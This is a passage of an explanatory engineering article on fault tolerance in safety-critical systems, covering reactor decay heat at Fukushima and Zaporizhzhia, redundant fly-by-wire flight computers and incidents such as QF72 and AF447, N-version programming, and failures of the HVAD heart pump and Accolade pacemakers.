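where P is the decay heat and P₀ is the reactor's power before the shutdown. Some textbooks use 0.062 instead of 0.066, which lowers every result by about 6%.

A reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat can generate about 1,000 MW of electricity. If it has run for a year, or 31.6 million seconds, then one day after shutdown t is 86,400 and the bracket is 0.103 − 0.032 = 0.071. The decay heat is therefore 0.47% of full power, or 14 MW.

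Evaporating a kilogram of water that is already at 100°C takes 2.26 megajoules. A day after it stopped, the reactor was still producing 14 MW of heat, or 14 megajoules a second, which boils off about 6.2 kg of water a second. That is 22 tonnes an hour, roughly one road tanker's load.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (MW) | Water boiled off (tonnes an hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
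| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 | 306 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 | 51 |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 | 22 |
| 1 month | 0.14% | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 4 years | 0.007% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The last row applies the formula well beyond the period it describes best, but the result is the right order of magnitude. The water figures are for normal air pressure. At the pressure inside a working reactor like those at Fukushima, a kilogram of water needs about a third less heat to evaporate, so the water boils away faster.

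### From the earthquake to the flood

The earthquake struck at 14:46, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The shaking cut off grid power, but emergency diesel generators started and supplied the power the reactors needed. The staff then thought they could bring the reactors to cold shutdown by following the prescribed procedures, according to the Japanese government's investigation in *IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. In cold shutdown, the water around the fuel is below its normal boiling point, so the reactor no longer has to be kept under pressure.

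The tsunami reached the buildings about 50 minutes after the earthquake. It flooded many power panels, and every diesel generator stopped except at Unit 6. Between 15:37 and 15:41, Units 1 to 3 lost all their alternating current (AC), which ran the large pumps. Units 1 and 2 also lost the direct current (DC) from their batteries, which ran the instruments and many valves.

| Unit | Power left after the flood | Cooling after the flood | When the core began to melt |
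| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Almost none | Evening of 11 March |
| 2 | None | A steam-driven pump, for nearly 70 hours | Evening of 14 March |
| 3 | Batteries | Steam-driven pumps, for about 35 hours with short gaps | Morning of 13 March |

Once the water level falls below the top of the fuel, the exposed part heats up quickly. At around 1,200°C, its zirconium casing reacts fast with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat. Hydrogen explosions destroyed the upper parts of the Unit 1 building on 12 March and the Unit 3 building two days later. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

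### The isolation condenser

Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Its two isolation condensers were large tanks of water outside the containment, the sealed shell around the reactor. Steam from the reactor rose through a pipe, condensed in tubes under the water and ran back down by gravity, while the water in the tanks boiled away into the air. According to the American Nuclear Society, such a system has enough water for about eight hours, after which somebody has to refill the tanks.

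The pipes to the condensers carried radioactive steam out of the containment, so a break in one could have drained the reactor into the building outside. Each condenser therefore had four valves in its pipes, two inside the containment with AC motors and two outside with DC motors. If instruments detected the high flow that a broken pipe would cause, a control circuit closed all four. The circuit was de-energize-to-trip, so losing its DC supply had the same effect as detecting a break.

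The condensers had started automatically at 14:52, and at 15:03 the operators turned them off because the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed. They then ran one condenser in short bursts by opening and closing one of its outer valves. They had last closed this valve about three minutes before Unit 1 lost power, so the condenser happened to be off at that moment, and reopening the valve required DC power.

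The loss of DC also sent the closing signal to the valves inside the containment. A motor-driven valve needs power to close as well as to open, so how far these valves closed depended on how long their AC supply lasted after the control circuit lost DC power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

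At 18:18 some DC power returned, and indicator lights showed that the outer valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam coming from the condenser, but the steam soon stopped. They feared that the tank was empty and closed one of the valves again. When workers checked the tank that October, it was still about two-thirds full. The inner valves had probably let very little steam through, but nobody in the control room could see their position.

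The site's emergency centre knew even less than the control room and went on believing until late that evening that the condenser was working. At 21:19 a gauge falsely showed the water 20 cm above the top of the fuel, because the column of reference water it depended on had partly boiled away. Fire engines began pumping water into Unit 1 at about 04:00 the next morning, many hours after its core had begun to melt.

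The designers had the valves close on loss of power, which protected against a leak outside the containment but disabled the only cooling system that could have run without power. This choice is defensible if one assumes that a dead control circuit is a local fault and that other cooling systems still work. But it helps only if a pipe breaks at about the same time as the power fails, because a powered circuit would detect the break anyway. An earthquake could cause both, but a plant without power seems far more likely to have intact pipes and need the condenser.

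Even if the valves had stayed open, the condenser's eight hours of water would have run out at about midnight, some four hours before the fire engines started pumping. But the condenser's tank was at ordinary air pressure, so refilling it with a fire pump would have been much easier than forcing water into a reactor at 70 times that pressure.

### Two pumps that ran on steam

Units 2 and 3 each had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. The American Nuclear Society gives the capacity of such pumps as 90 to 180 cubic metres of water an hour, depending on the reactor, which is more than enough to replace the water that decay heat boils off after the first hour. The operators at Unit 2 restarted their pump at 15:39, two minutes before they lost all power. Three minutes later, they would have had no power to restart it. The loss of power cut off Unit 1's condenser but left the valves of Unit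 2's pump open, and the pump ran for nearly three days with nothing controlling it.

At Unit 3 the batteries survived, and the operators made them last for more than a day by switching off nonessential equipment. Early on 13 March they worried that a second steam-driven pump, which had taken over from the first, would break down as the reactor's pressure fell. They stopped it at 02:42 without first checking that its replacement, a diesel fire pump that could only work against low pressure, could take over. The relief valves that should have kept the pressure down then failed to open because the batteries were too weak. Within about an hour the pressure rose from roughly 6 bar to 41, far more than the fire pump could overcome, and the operators could not restart the steam-driven pump.

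### Buying time without the grid

The changes engineers made after the accident, and the newer reactor designs already available by then, all provide cooling for a limited period under certain assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation condenser | The valves are open and the pipes intact | About 8 hours, then the tank needs refilling |
| Passive cooling in the AP1000 | A few valves move once, and the tanks and pipes survive | 72 hours, then a pump has to refill the roof tank |
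| Batteries | They stay dry, and something else does the pumping | Usually 4 to 8 hours, longer if operators switch off other equipment |
| Portable pumps and generators | Crews can reach the reactor, connect the hoses and lower its pressure | As long as fuel and water keep arriving |

Passive cooling relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm fluids instead of pumps. In the AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse, the reactor's heat boils water in a tank inside the containment. The steam condenses on the inner surface of the steel shell and runs back into the tank. Water from a second tank on the roof trickles over the outside of the shell, and the heat escapes into the air. The valves that start this process open when they lose power, whereas those on Unit 1's condenser were designed to close.

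Cooling a reactor for 72 hours after shutdown is a more practical goal than it may seem, because decay heat falls over time. By the Way-Wigner formula, a 3,000 MW reactor gives off enough heat to boil away about 330 tonnes of water in the first eight hours and about 1,600 tonnes in the first 72, so cooling it for nine times as long takes only about five times as much water. The heat released over those three days equals what the reactor produces in about 20 minutes at full power.

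Batteries are too small to run the main pumps. They power the instruments and operate the valves that start a steam-driven pump or release pressure. Longer battery life therefore helps mainly in a plant whose other equipment needs little electricity. It would not have helped Unit 1, where the batteries were under water.

Portable equipment is the most flexible of these responses because it doesn't depend on which installed system has failed. American plants now keep spare pumps and generators on site, and two national depots hold more. The plan is to rely first on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then on the portable equipment at the plant, and finally on deliveries from outside. The second step can be hard. At Fukushima, debris and radiation slowed the crews, and workers had to connect car batteries to open relief valves. Some of the water from the fire engines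 ran off through side pipes instead of reaching the fuel.

### Zaporizhzhia: four years of shutdown

The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022, has six reactors, each about the size of the one in the worked example. None has generated electricity since September 2022, but the plant still needs outside power to cool the fuel in its reactors and storage pools. Before the war it had ten high-voltage lines, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. Since then it has often had only one.

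On 23 September 2025 military activity damaged the last working power line to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, causing its tenth complete loss of outside power since the invasion and by far the longest up to then. A week later, UN News' *Ukraine* (2025) reported eight diesel generators running, nine on standby and three under maintenance. Repair crews restored the line after exactly one month, under a local ceasefire that the IAEA had negotiated (Nuclear Engineering International, *Power restored to ZNPP*).

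The losses of external power then became more frequent. The first ten were spread over more than three and a half years, and the next 18 over 14 months. One that began on 20 August 2026 lasted 18 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The 28th came on 25 November 2026. *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026) reports that on 1 December the plant was still running on diesel, and that the head of Russia's nuclear corporation had proposed a ceasefire for repairs but Ukraine had not yet responded.

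The plant has 19 diesel generators, so it can tolerate several breaking down. But they all need fuel, so a shortage would be a common-cause failure. Nuclear Engineering International reported in August that the site's fuel store had last received a delivery in March and that fighting had delayed the one planned for May.

The plant's great advantage is the age of its fuel, which allows more time if cooling fails. To estimate how much more, suppose a reactor contains 200 tonnes of water at 40°C, all cooling stops, and the fuel becomes exposed once 100 tonnes have boiled away. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation excludes heat lost through the walls.

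| Time since shutdown | Warming without cooling | Time until the fuel is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 60°C an hour | Between 5 and 6 hours |
| 1 month | 18°C an hour | 18 hours |
| 4 years | 21°C a day | About 15 days |

The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, gives a similar figure for the real plant. Its *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026) estimates that an accident would take about three weeks to develop after a total loss of power. ANVS bases this estimate on fuel in storage pools, where the water would slowly evaporate. The reactors also contain fuel, which the IAEA has warned could melt if a complete blackout lasted too long.

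Starting from cold water also helps. One of the reactors stayed in hot shutdown for a long time, mainly to heat the nearby town of Enerhodar. When it joined the other five in cold shutdown, the IAEA's *Update 223* noted that this state gives staff several more days to respond if cooling stops.

In November 2026 the staff used this slack to save diesel. They cut the running generators from four to two, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports, and switched off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. Only the cooling pumps for the storage pools at Units 1 and 6 kept running. The water in the reactors was warming but still within normal limits, and the staff planned to restart the pumps from time to time. At Fukushima, losing cooling for a few hours on the first evening was enough to destroy a core.

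The plant had enough diesel to run two generators for more than ten days. With three weeks of slow heating after that, it had about a month, the length of the outage in autumn 2025. The low decay heat gives people time to repair a power line or bring in diesel, but in a war they may not be able to do either.

Spent fuel can eventually reach a state that needs no pumps. After several years under water, it is usually cool enough to move into sealed dry containers, where air flowing past the outside carries away the remaining heat. Zaporizhzhia stores some of its older fuel this way. Moving the rest would take working cranes, reliable electricity and trained crews, and some of that fuel may need more time to cool.

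## Fly-by-wire aircraft: control that has to survive its own faults

The crew of an airliner that loses its flight controls has far less time to respond than the operators of a shut-down reactor that loses its cooling. Gusts and changes of speed keep disturbing the aircraft's path, and pilots or computers have to correct for them until it is on the ground. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers make many of these corrections. They receive electrical signals from the pilot's stick and calculate how far to move the control surfaces, such as the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. A faulty computer has to stop sending commands, and another has to take over at once.

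In 1989, an engine burst on United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The aircraft was not fly-by-wire, but it depended on those systems for control. The crew steered for about 45 minutes by varying the thrust of the other two engines, then crashed on the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

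### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people in it. Their guidance sets the acceptable rate at about one per billion flight hours for each such failure. The figure began with accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of these, so the regulators allowed new designs one accident from system faults in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

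10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience rather than counted. A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could be catastrophic.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a flight computer long enough to demonstrate this rate. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that measuring the reliability of such software is infeasible for this reason. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, and the result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently.

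If each of three flight computers fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that all three fail independently in the same hour is one in a trillion, a thousand times better than the target of one in a billion. But if one failure in 1,000 has a common cause that disables all three, the system fails once in ten million hours, which is 100 times worse than the target. The system meets the target only if no more than one failure in 100,000 has a common cause.

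### Nine lanes in the Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers and four actuator control electronics units, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The control units convert the positions of the pilots' controls into digital values and send them to the computers. The computers calculate how far each control surface should move, and the control units drive the surfaces. Losing one control unit completely has the same effect as losing one hydraulic system.

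The Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh described the flight computers in a 1996 paper. Each contains three lanes, which are separate computers with their own processors and power supplies. The three processors in a flight computer come from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one chip design should affect only one lane in each computer. The lanes' software is less diverse. In a forum post titled *Ada / Boeing 777*, the Lockheed engineer Garlington (1996) recalled that the lanes run the same source code, translated by three different compilers.

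In outline, a command to the elevators goes through these steps:

1. In each flight computer, one lane is in command and the other two monitor it.
2. The command lane calculates an elevator angle and sends it to the other two flight computers.
3. Each flight computer compares the three proposed angles and selects the middle one.
4. If the monitoring lanes find that the command lane is wrong, they cut off its output and another lane takes command.

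If the three computers output elevator commands of 2.0, 2.1 and 15 degrees, the middle value is 2.1, whereas the average would be 6.4. Selecting the middle value keeps the 15-degree command from reaching the elevators even before the monitoring lanes have identified the faulty lane. That lane then stops sending commands, and the aircraft keeps full control.

When a computer has only two lanes left, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. The cautious response is to shut off that computer and fly on the other two computers. But permanently shutting off a lane wastes redundancy if its fault was momentary. *Airborne Advanced Reconfigurable Computer System (ARCS)*, a design study for airliners, defined a computer that would drop from three channels to two and then one, and recover its redundancy if a fault turned out to be transient.

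If all three flight computers fail, the control units can pass the pilots' commands directly to the surfaces. The 777 also has cables from the cockpit to a few of its surfaces, in case the electronics fail altogether.

### Airbus: checking in pairs, then giving up functions in order

The Airbus A320 uses five computers for pitch and roll, with different hardware and software to guard against shared design faults, as PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer* describes. Two are elevator aileron computers and three are spoiler and elevator computers. Each has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run separately written programs. If the two channels' results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself.

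When the two channels in a computer disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so Airbus's design stops using the whole computer and transfers its work to another. The second elevator aileron computer (ELAC) normally controls pitch. If it fails, the first ELAC takes over, and if that fails too, the spoiler and elevator computers do.

When the aircraft has lost too many computers or sensors, the remaining computers change the control law, the set of rules that turns stick movements into surface movements. On the A320, the steps are roughly as follows:

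| Control law | When it applies | What the stick does in pitch | Protection against pilot error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | No faults, and after most single faults | Commands a change in the flight path | Prevents stalls, excessive speed, steep angles and overloading of the structure |
| Alternate | After certain combinations of faults | The same | Still limits the load on the structure, but most other protections are lost or weaker |
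| Direct | After further faults, or when the crew lowers the landing gear in alternate law | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick | None, though warnings remain |

If every computer fails, the pilots still have a wheel that adjusts the tailplane and pedals that move the rudder. These controls are meant to keep the aircraft steady while the crew restart the computers.

The order makes sense because each step removes functions that need more reliable data than the aircraft still has. Stall protection needs an accurate angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Direct law needs little more than the position of the stick, so an aircraft with unreliable sensors can still be controllable.

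But each step also gives the pilots more to do, usually when they are already dealing with a fault. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law, which has no stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the controls stayed in alternate law. Alternate law worked as Airbus intended, but it was safe only if the crew understood which protections they had lost.

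### Landing in fog

Automatic landing systems need to respond differently to the same fault at different heights. European rules use "fail-passive" in its usual aviation sense, meaning that the pilot has to take over the landing after a failure. They classify a system as fail-operational if the rest of it can complete the approach and landing automatically after a failure below a set height. After that first failure, the system is only fail-passive because no spare remains.

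A fail-passive system is of little use to a pilot who can't see the runway, so crews use it with a decision height, typically 50 feet, and climb away if they can't see enough at that height to land. Regulators can allow landings with no decision height when the system is fail-operational.

Fail-operational landings have an alert height instead, usually 100 or 200 feet above the runway. If a required part of the redundant system fails above the alert height, the crew break off the approach, unless conditions allow them to continue under the rules for a less capable system. If it fails below that height, they continue the landing.

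An airliner that continues its landing with a known fault is exposed to a further failure for only a very short time. Approaching at 140 knots on a normal three-degree slope, it descends about 12 feet a second and covers the last 200 feet in roughly 16 seconds. Suppose that landing and slowing down take 36 seconds, or a hundredth of an hour, and that the surviving autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails in that time is one in a million. Climbing away from just above the ground in fog, with a system that has just developed a fault, could easily be riskier. Higher up, the crew have room to climb away and time to work out what is wrong.

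### Do separate programs fail separately?

Two identical computers will fail together if their shared program contains a mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the results. The method's value depends on how often different teams' programs fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that takes simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

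At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had been independent, about 130 such inputs would have been likely. Their published counts also show how much voting between three versions would have helped:

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs |
| --- | --- |
| One version | About 700 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Three versions voting, with the failures that occurred | About 37 |

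Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 19, which is worthwhile, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the failures had been independent.

The students did not need to copy each other or make identical mistakes for this to happen, because some inputs were harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why this matters. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

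average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input but never fails on the rest. A single version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000.

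Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues, who pioneered N-version programming, objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. They thought a better specification, stricter separation of the programmers and more testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, not whether several versions are better than one. They added that other experiments had also found versions failing together. In 1997 Les Hatton used their data to argue that three versions were still likely to be more reliable than one good version.

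Multiplying failure rates to reach one in a billion requires the failures to be almost perfectly independent, and neither side had evidence of that, though the critics may well be right that professional teams would do better than students. Garlington, the Lockheed engineer, drew a harsher conclusion from the experiment and his own experience, that diversity in code "don't mean much", which seems too strong given the factor of 19.

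### Qantas flight 72

Redundant computers can also fail together when they receive the same false data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the three units that measure the aircraft's motion and the surrounding air began sending false spikes in all its data. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down.

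The computers had a filter for such spikes. When a reading suddenly departed from the others, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the current readings. A single brief spike would be over by then. But flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the filter could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The later spike arrived just as the computers stopped holding the old value, and they treated it as real. The reading indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers lowered the nose.

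FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*, an accident summary, puts the second event at 04:45 and the landing at 05:32. For those 47 minutes, the crew had to fly an aircraft they thought might pitch down again.

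Checking the command channel against the monitoring channel could not catch this error if both used the same false angle. The aircraft had two other sensor units with good data, and selecting the middle of the three readings would have rejected the spikes. The harm came from a protective function acting on a false demand, much like a spurious trip in a chemical plant. The same spikes would not have affected the elevators in direct law, which has no stall protection.

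Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB, 2011). Investigators never established what had triggered the spikes, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, which is less than 3% of a billion hours.

### The 2025 JetBlue upset and the A320 fleet

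On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of US accident records, lists minor injuries to 22 of the 124 people on board and a loss of about 100 feet. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred while one ELAC was taking over from the other. The notice does not establish whether the switchover caused the pitch-down or helped to end it.

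JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to the maintenance report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. AeroMorning reported that Airbus had presented L104 as a way to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

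European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The order covered around 6,000 aircraft worldwide. The regulators could stop this many at once because they only had to keep them on the ground. On most, technicians could restore the previous software within a few hours, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), while some older aircraft needed different hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need the change, at three hours of labour each. FLYING reported that US airlines largely avoided major disruption.

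The suspected mechanism is a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle flips a bit in a chip's memory or processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that voting between channels is the main defence, since a particle will normally disturb only one of them. Software can also repair corrupted data. In the Airbus A380's landing gear, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of each critical value and used the other two to repair a corrupted one. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not check and whose data had too little protection of this kind. Thales, which makes the computer, said it was not responsible for the software in question, according to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a discussion among safety engineers.

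Finding a vulnerability does not prove that a particle caused this upset. A flipped bit does no lasting damage to a chip, so the evidence may be hard to find. The US investigation was still open in May 2026, when Daniels wrote that Airbus had released no further information. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allowed airlines to install other approved versions. It still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

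## Heart pumps, pacemakers and ventilators: devices whose stopping can kill

A patient with a failing heart may need a pump for years, whereas an airliner with a control fault needs its controls only until it lands. Removing the pump for repair means major surgery.

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, distinguishes basic safety from essential performance. Basic safety concerns direct physical hazards such as electric shocks and burns. Essential performance is a clinical function that would create an unacceptable risk if it were lost or declined beyond limits the manufacturer specifies. A ventilator that switches itself off can still have basic safety, because it won't shock or burn anyone, but a patient who depends on it can suffocate.

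The standard also requires equipment to be "single fault safe", meaning that it must remain free of unacceptable risk when one protective measure is defective or one abnormal condition is present. Designers may disregard a second fault if it is very improbable, or if someone will discover the first fault before the second occurs. IEC 60601-1 does not cover implanted devices, which fall under the ISO 14708 family of standards, but both ideas are useful for judging those devices too.

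### What a ventilator needs when something breaks

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Different single faults call for different protection:

| Single fault | Protection | What the protection depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mains power fails | An internal battery takes over and an alarm sounds | A charged battery |
| The breathing hose comes off | An alarm for low pressure | Someone nearby who can reconnect the hose |
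| The ventilator stops delivering air | A valve lets the patient breathe room air | A patient who can still breathe |
| The same, with a paralysed patient | An alarm, and a bag that staff squeeze by hand | Staff who arrive within a few minutes |

A ventilator's backup battery typically lasts half an hour or more, long enough to start a hospital's generator or fetch another ventilator. The alarm for a complete power failure needs its own small energy store, because the failure would otherwise silence it.

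Under ISO 80601-2-12, the standard for critical-care ventilators, essential performance is either delivering ventilation within the alarm limits or raising an alarm. A ventilator that stops and sounds an alarm can therefore meet the requirement. This is reasonable in an intensive care unit, where a nurse can ventilate the patient by hand with a bag, but an alarm is much less useful to someone alone at home.

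### A heart pump that might not restart

The HeartWare HVAD is a pump for people with end-stage heart failure. According to *Medtronic HeartWare Ventricular Assist Device (HVAD) System*, an overview from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the pump sits next to the heart, draws blood from the weak left ventricle and pushes it into the aorta, the body's main artery. A cable through the skin connects it to a controller outside the body, which runs on batteries or mains power.

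A stopped HVAD can be worse for the patient than having no pump. The HVAD spins continuously and has no valves, unlike older heart pumps, which had valves and filled and emptied like the heart. When a continuous pump stops, blood that the heart has pushed into the aorta runs back through the pump into the ventricle (Köhne, 2020, *Review and reflections about pulsatile ventricular assist devices from history to future*). This raises the pressure in the ventricle and leaves the organs with less blood. Doctors can briefly switch off a pump with valves to see whether the heart has recovered, but a prolonged shutdown of a continuous pump is dangerous.

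Continuous pumps are more dangerous when they stop, but they stop much less often and have been the better choice overall. Köhne gives a rate of 0.51 failures per patient per year for an older pump, the HeartMate XVE, and 0.06 for its continuous successor, the HeartMate II. In a trial of the two kinds of pump, 55% of patients with continuous pumps were alive after two years, compared with 24% of those with the other kind.

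In June 2021 Medtronic, which had bought HeartWare, stopped selling the HVAD. FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) gives two reasons. Patients with the HVAD had more deaths and neurological problems, such as strokes, than patients with rival pumps. The pump could also stop, and then restart late or fail to restart. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) breaks down the restart complaints it had received since 2009:

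| State of the pump | Complaints | Deaths | Pumps removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stators working | 26 | 4 | 5 |
| One stator working (back-up mode) | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 106 | 14 | 13 |

A stator is the fixed part of a motor, whose magnetic field turns the rotor. The HVAD has two, so that if the connection to one breaks, the other keeps the pump running. Three-quarters of the complaints came from pumps relying on one stator, presumably because one produces less torque than two to start a stationary rotor.

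Medtronic links the restart fault to contact between the rotor and its housing, which increases friction. Its notice, *Pump delay or failure to restart*, states that the fault does not stop a running pump. It does harm only after the pump has stopped for another reason, such as a change of controller. *Controller and battery changes due to technical problems related to the HVAD®*, a report from one hospital, notes that patients have no pump support during the exchange. None of its patients died from this, but the report describes the risk as high.

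This undermines the assumption that someone will repair the first fault before a second one matters. Replacing a faulty controller is the right repair, but it stops the pump, which can expose the restart fault.

### Why most patients kept the pump

When sales ended, about 4,000 people had an HVAD, roughly half of them in the United States. Medtronic and the FDA advised against removing pumps that were working properly, because the risks of surgery would generally outweigh the benefits.

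For most patients, the risk of a restart failure alone could not justify an operation to prevent it. By Medtronic's figures, a typical pump has a 0.4% chance of a late or failed restart within three years, and a 0.1% chance of one that leads to death, an exchange of the pump or its decommissioning. The operation would therefore need a death rate below one in 1,000, which is hardly plausible for heart surgery on people this ill.

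There is little evidence on how dangerous an elective exchange would be. *Evolution of thrombolytic therapy in patients with HeartWare ventricular assist device thrombosis* reports on 18 patients whose HVADs were exchanged; 72% were alive after three months. But these patients had blood clots in their pumps and many were already unstable, so a planned operation on a healthier patient should be safer.

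The case for surgery was stronger in one group of 174 pumps. Medtronic estimates that these pumps had a 31.3% chance of restarting late or failing to restart within three years, and puts the chance of a resulting death, pump exchange or decommissioning over the same period at 27%. Fifteen of the deaths linked to restart problems occurred in this group. Doctors had to weigh the risk for each of these patients individually, as the official advice allowed.

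The HVAD's higher stroke risk was a separate argument for switching pumps. In the ENDURANCE trial, published in 2017, 29.7% of HVAD patients had a stroke within two years, compared with 12.1% of HeartMate II patients. That is a good reason to choose another pump for a new patient, but a patient who already has an HVAD would need a second operation to switch, and that operation can also cause a stroke.

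Switching the pump off and leaving it in place is not a simple alternative. Doctors usually have to block the tube to the aorta, because blood would otherwise flow back through the pump. The patient's heart also has to pump enough blood without help.

The practical answer was to avoid stopping the pump. FDA's *Recommendations for Patients and Health Care Providers* tells patients to keep two power sources connected and never to disconnect both at once. Patients with higher-risk pumps should contact their clinic before changing a controller, so the exchange can take place there. FDA's *Recalls Related to the HVAD System* records that Medtronic also began offering hospitals a back-up controller with modified restart software in 2022.

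The modified controller does not always work. Medtronic's *Data through June 2025* describes a patient at home whose controller unexpectedly lost power. Hospital staff connected a standard back-up controller, but the power losses continued and the pump would not restart. The modified controller also failed to start it.

Medtronic had distributed 23,027 pumps and, by January 2026, had counted 296 late or failed restarts and 73 related deaths. The number of events had nearly tripled since the company stopped selling the pump. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but ending sales did not fix the pumps that patients already had, and about a thousand people were still living with one.

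### A pacemaker's permanent Safety Mode

Unlike the HVAD, which had no safe way to stop, Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers had a back-up mode for serious faults. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Some patients need only an occasional pulse, but "pacemaker-dependent" patients may faint or die if the pulses stop.

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traces the problem to the battery. In some pacemakers built before September 2018, an unexpected concentration of lithium salts could raise the battery's internal resistance as it aged. The fault then developed as follows:

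1. The pacemaker does something that needs extra power, usually communicating with a doctor's programmer.
2. The battery's voltage drops below the minimum and the pacemaker resets.
3. After three resets within 48 hours, the pacemaker enters Safety Mode.
4. It stays there until surgeons replace it, and doctors cannot adjust its pacing settings.

In Safety Mode, the pacemaker keeps pacing at a fixed 72.5 beats a minute, or one pulse every 0.83 seconds. If it detects a natural heartbeat, it withholds the pulse and restarts its timer. This prevents it from competing with the heart's own rhythm, but if it mistakes another signal for a heartbeat, it can withhold a pulse the patient needs.

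Safety Mode's fixed settings make false heartbeat detections more likely. It measures voltage between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case in the chest. This arrangement, called unipolar sensing, also picks up signals from the chest muscles, and the sensitivity is so high, at 0.25 millivolts, that the pacemaker can mistake them for heartbeats. If these signals keep arriving less than 0.83 seconds apart, a patient who depends on the pacemaker may get no pulses. Safety Mode is supposed to pace anyway when it detects electrical noise, but this helps only if it classifies the muscle signals as noise.

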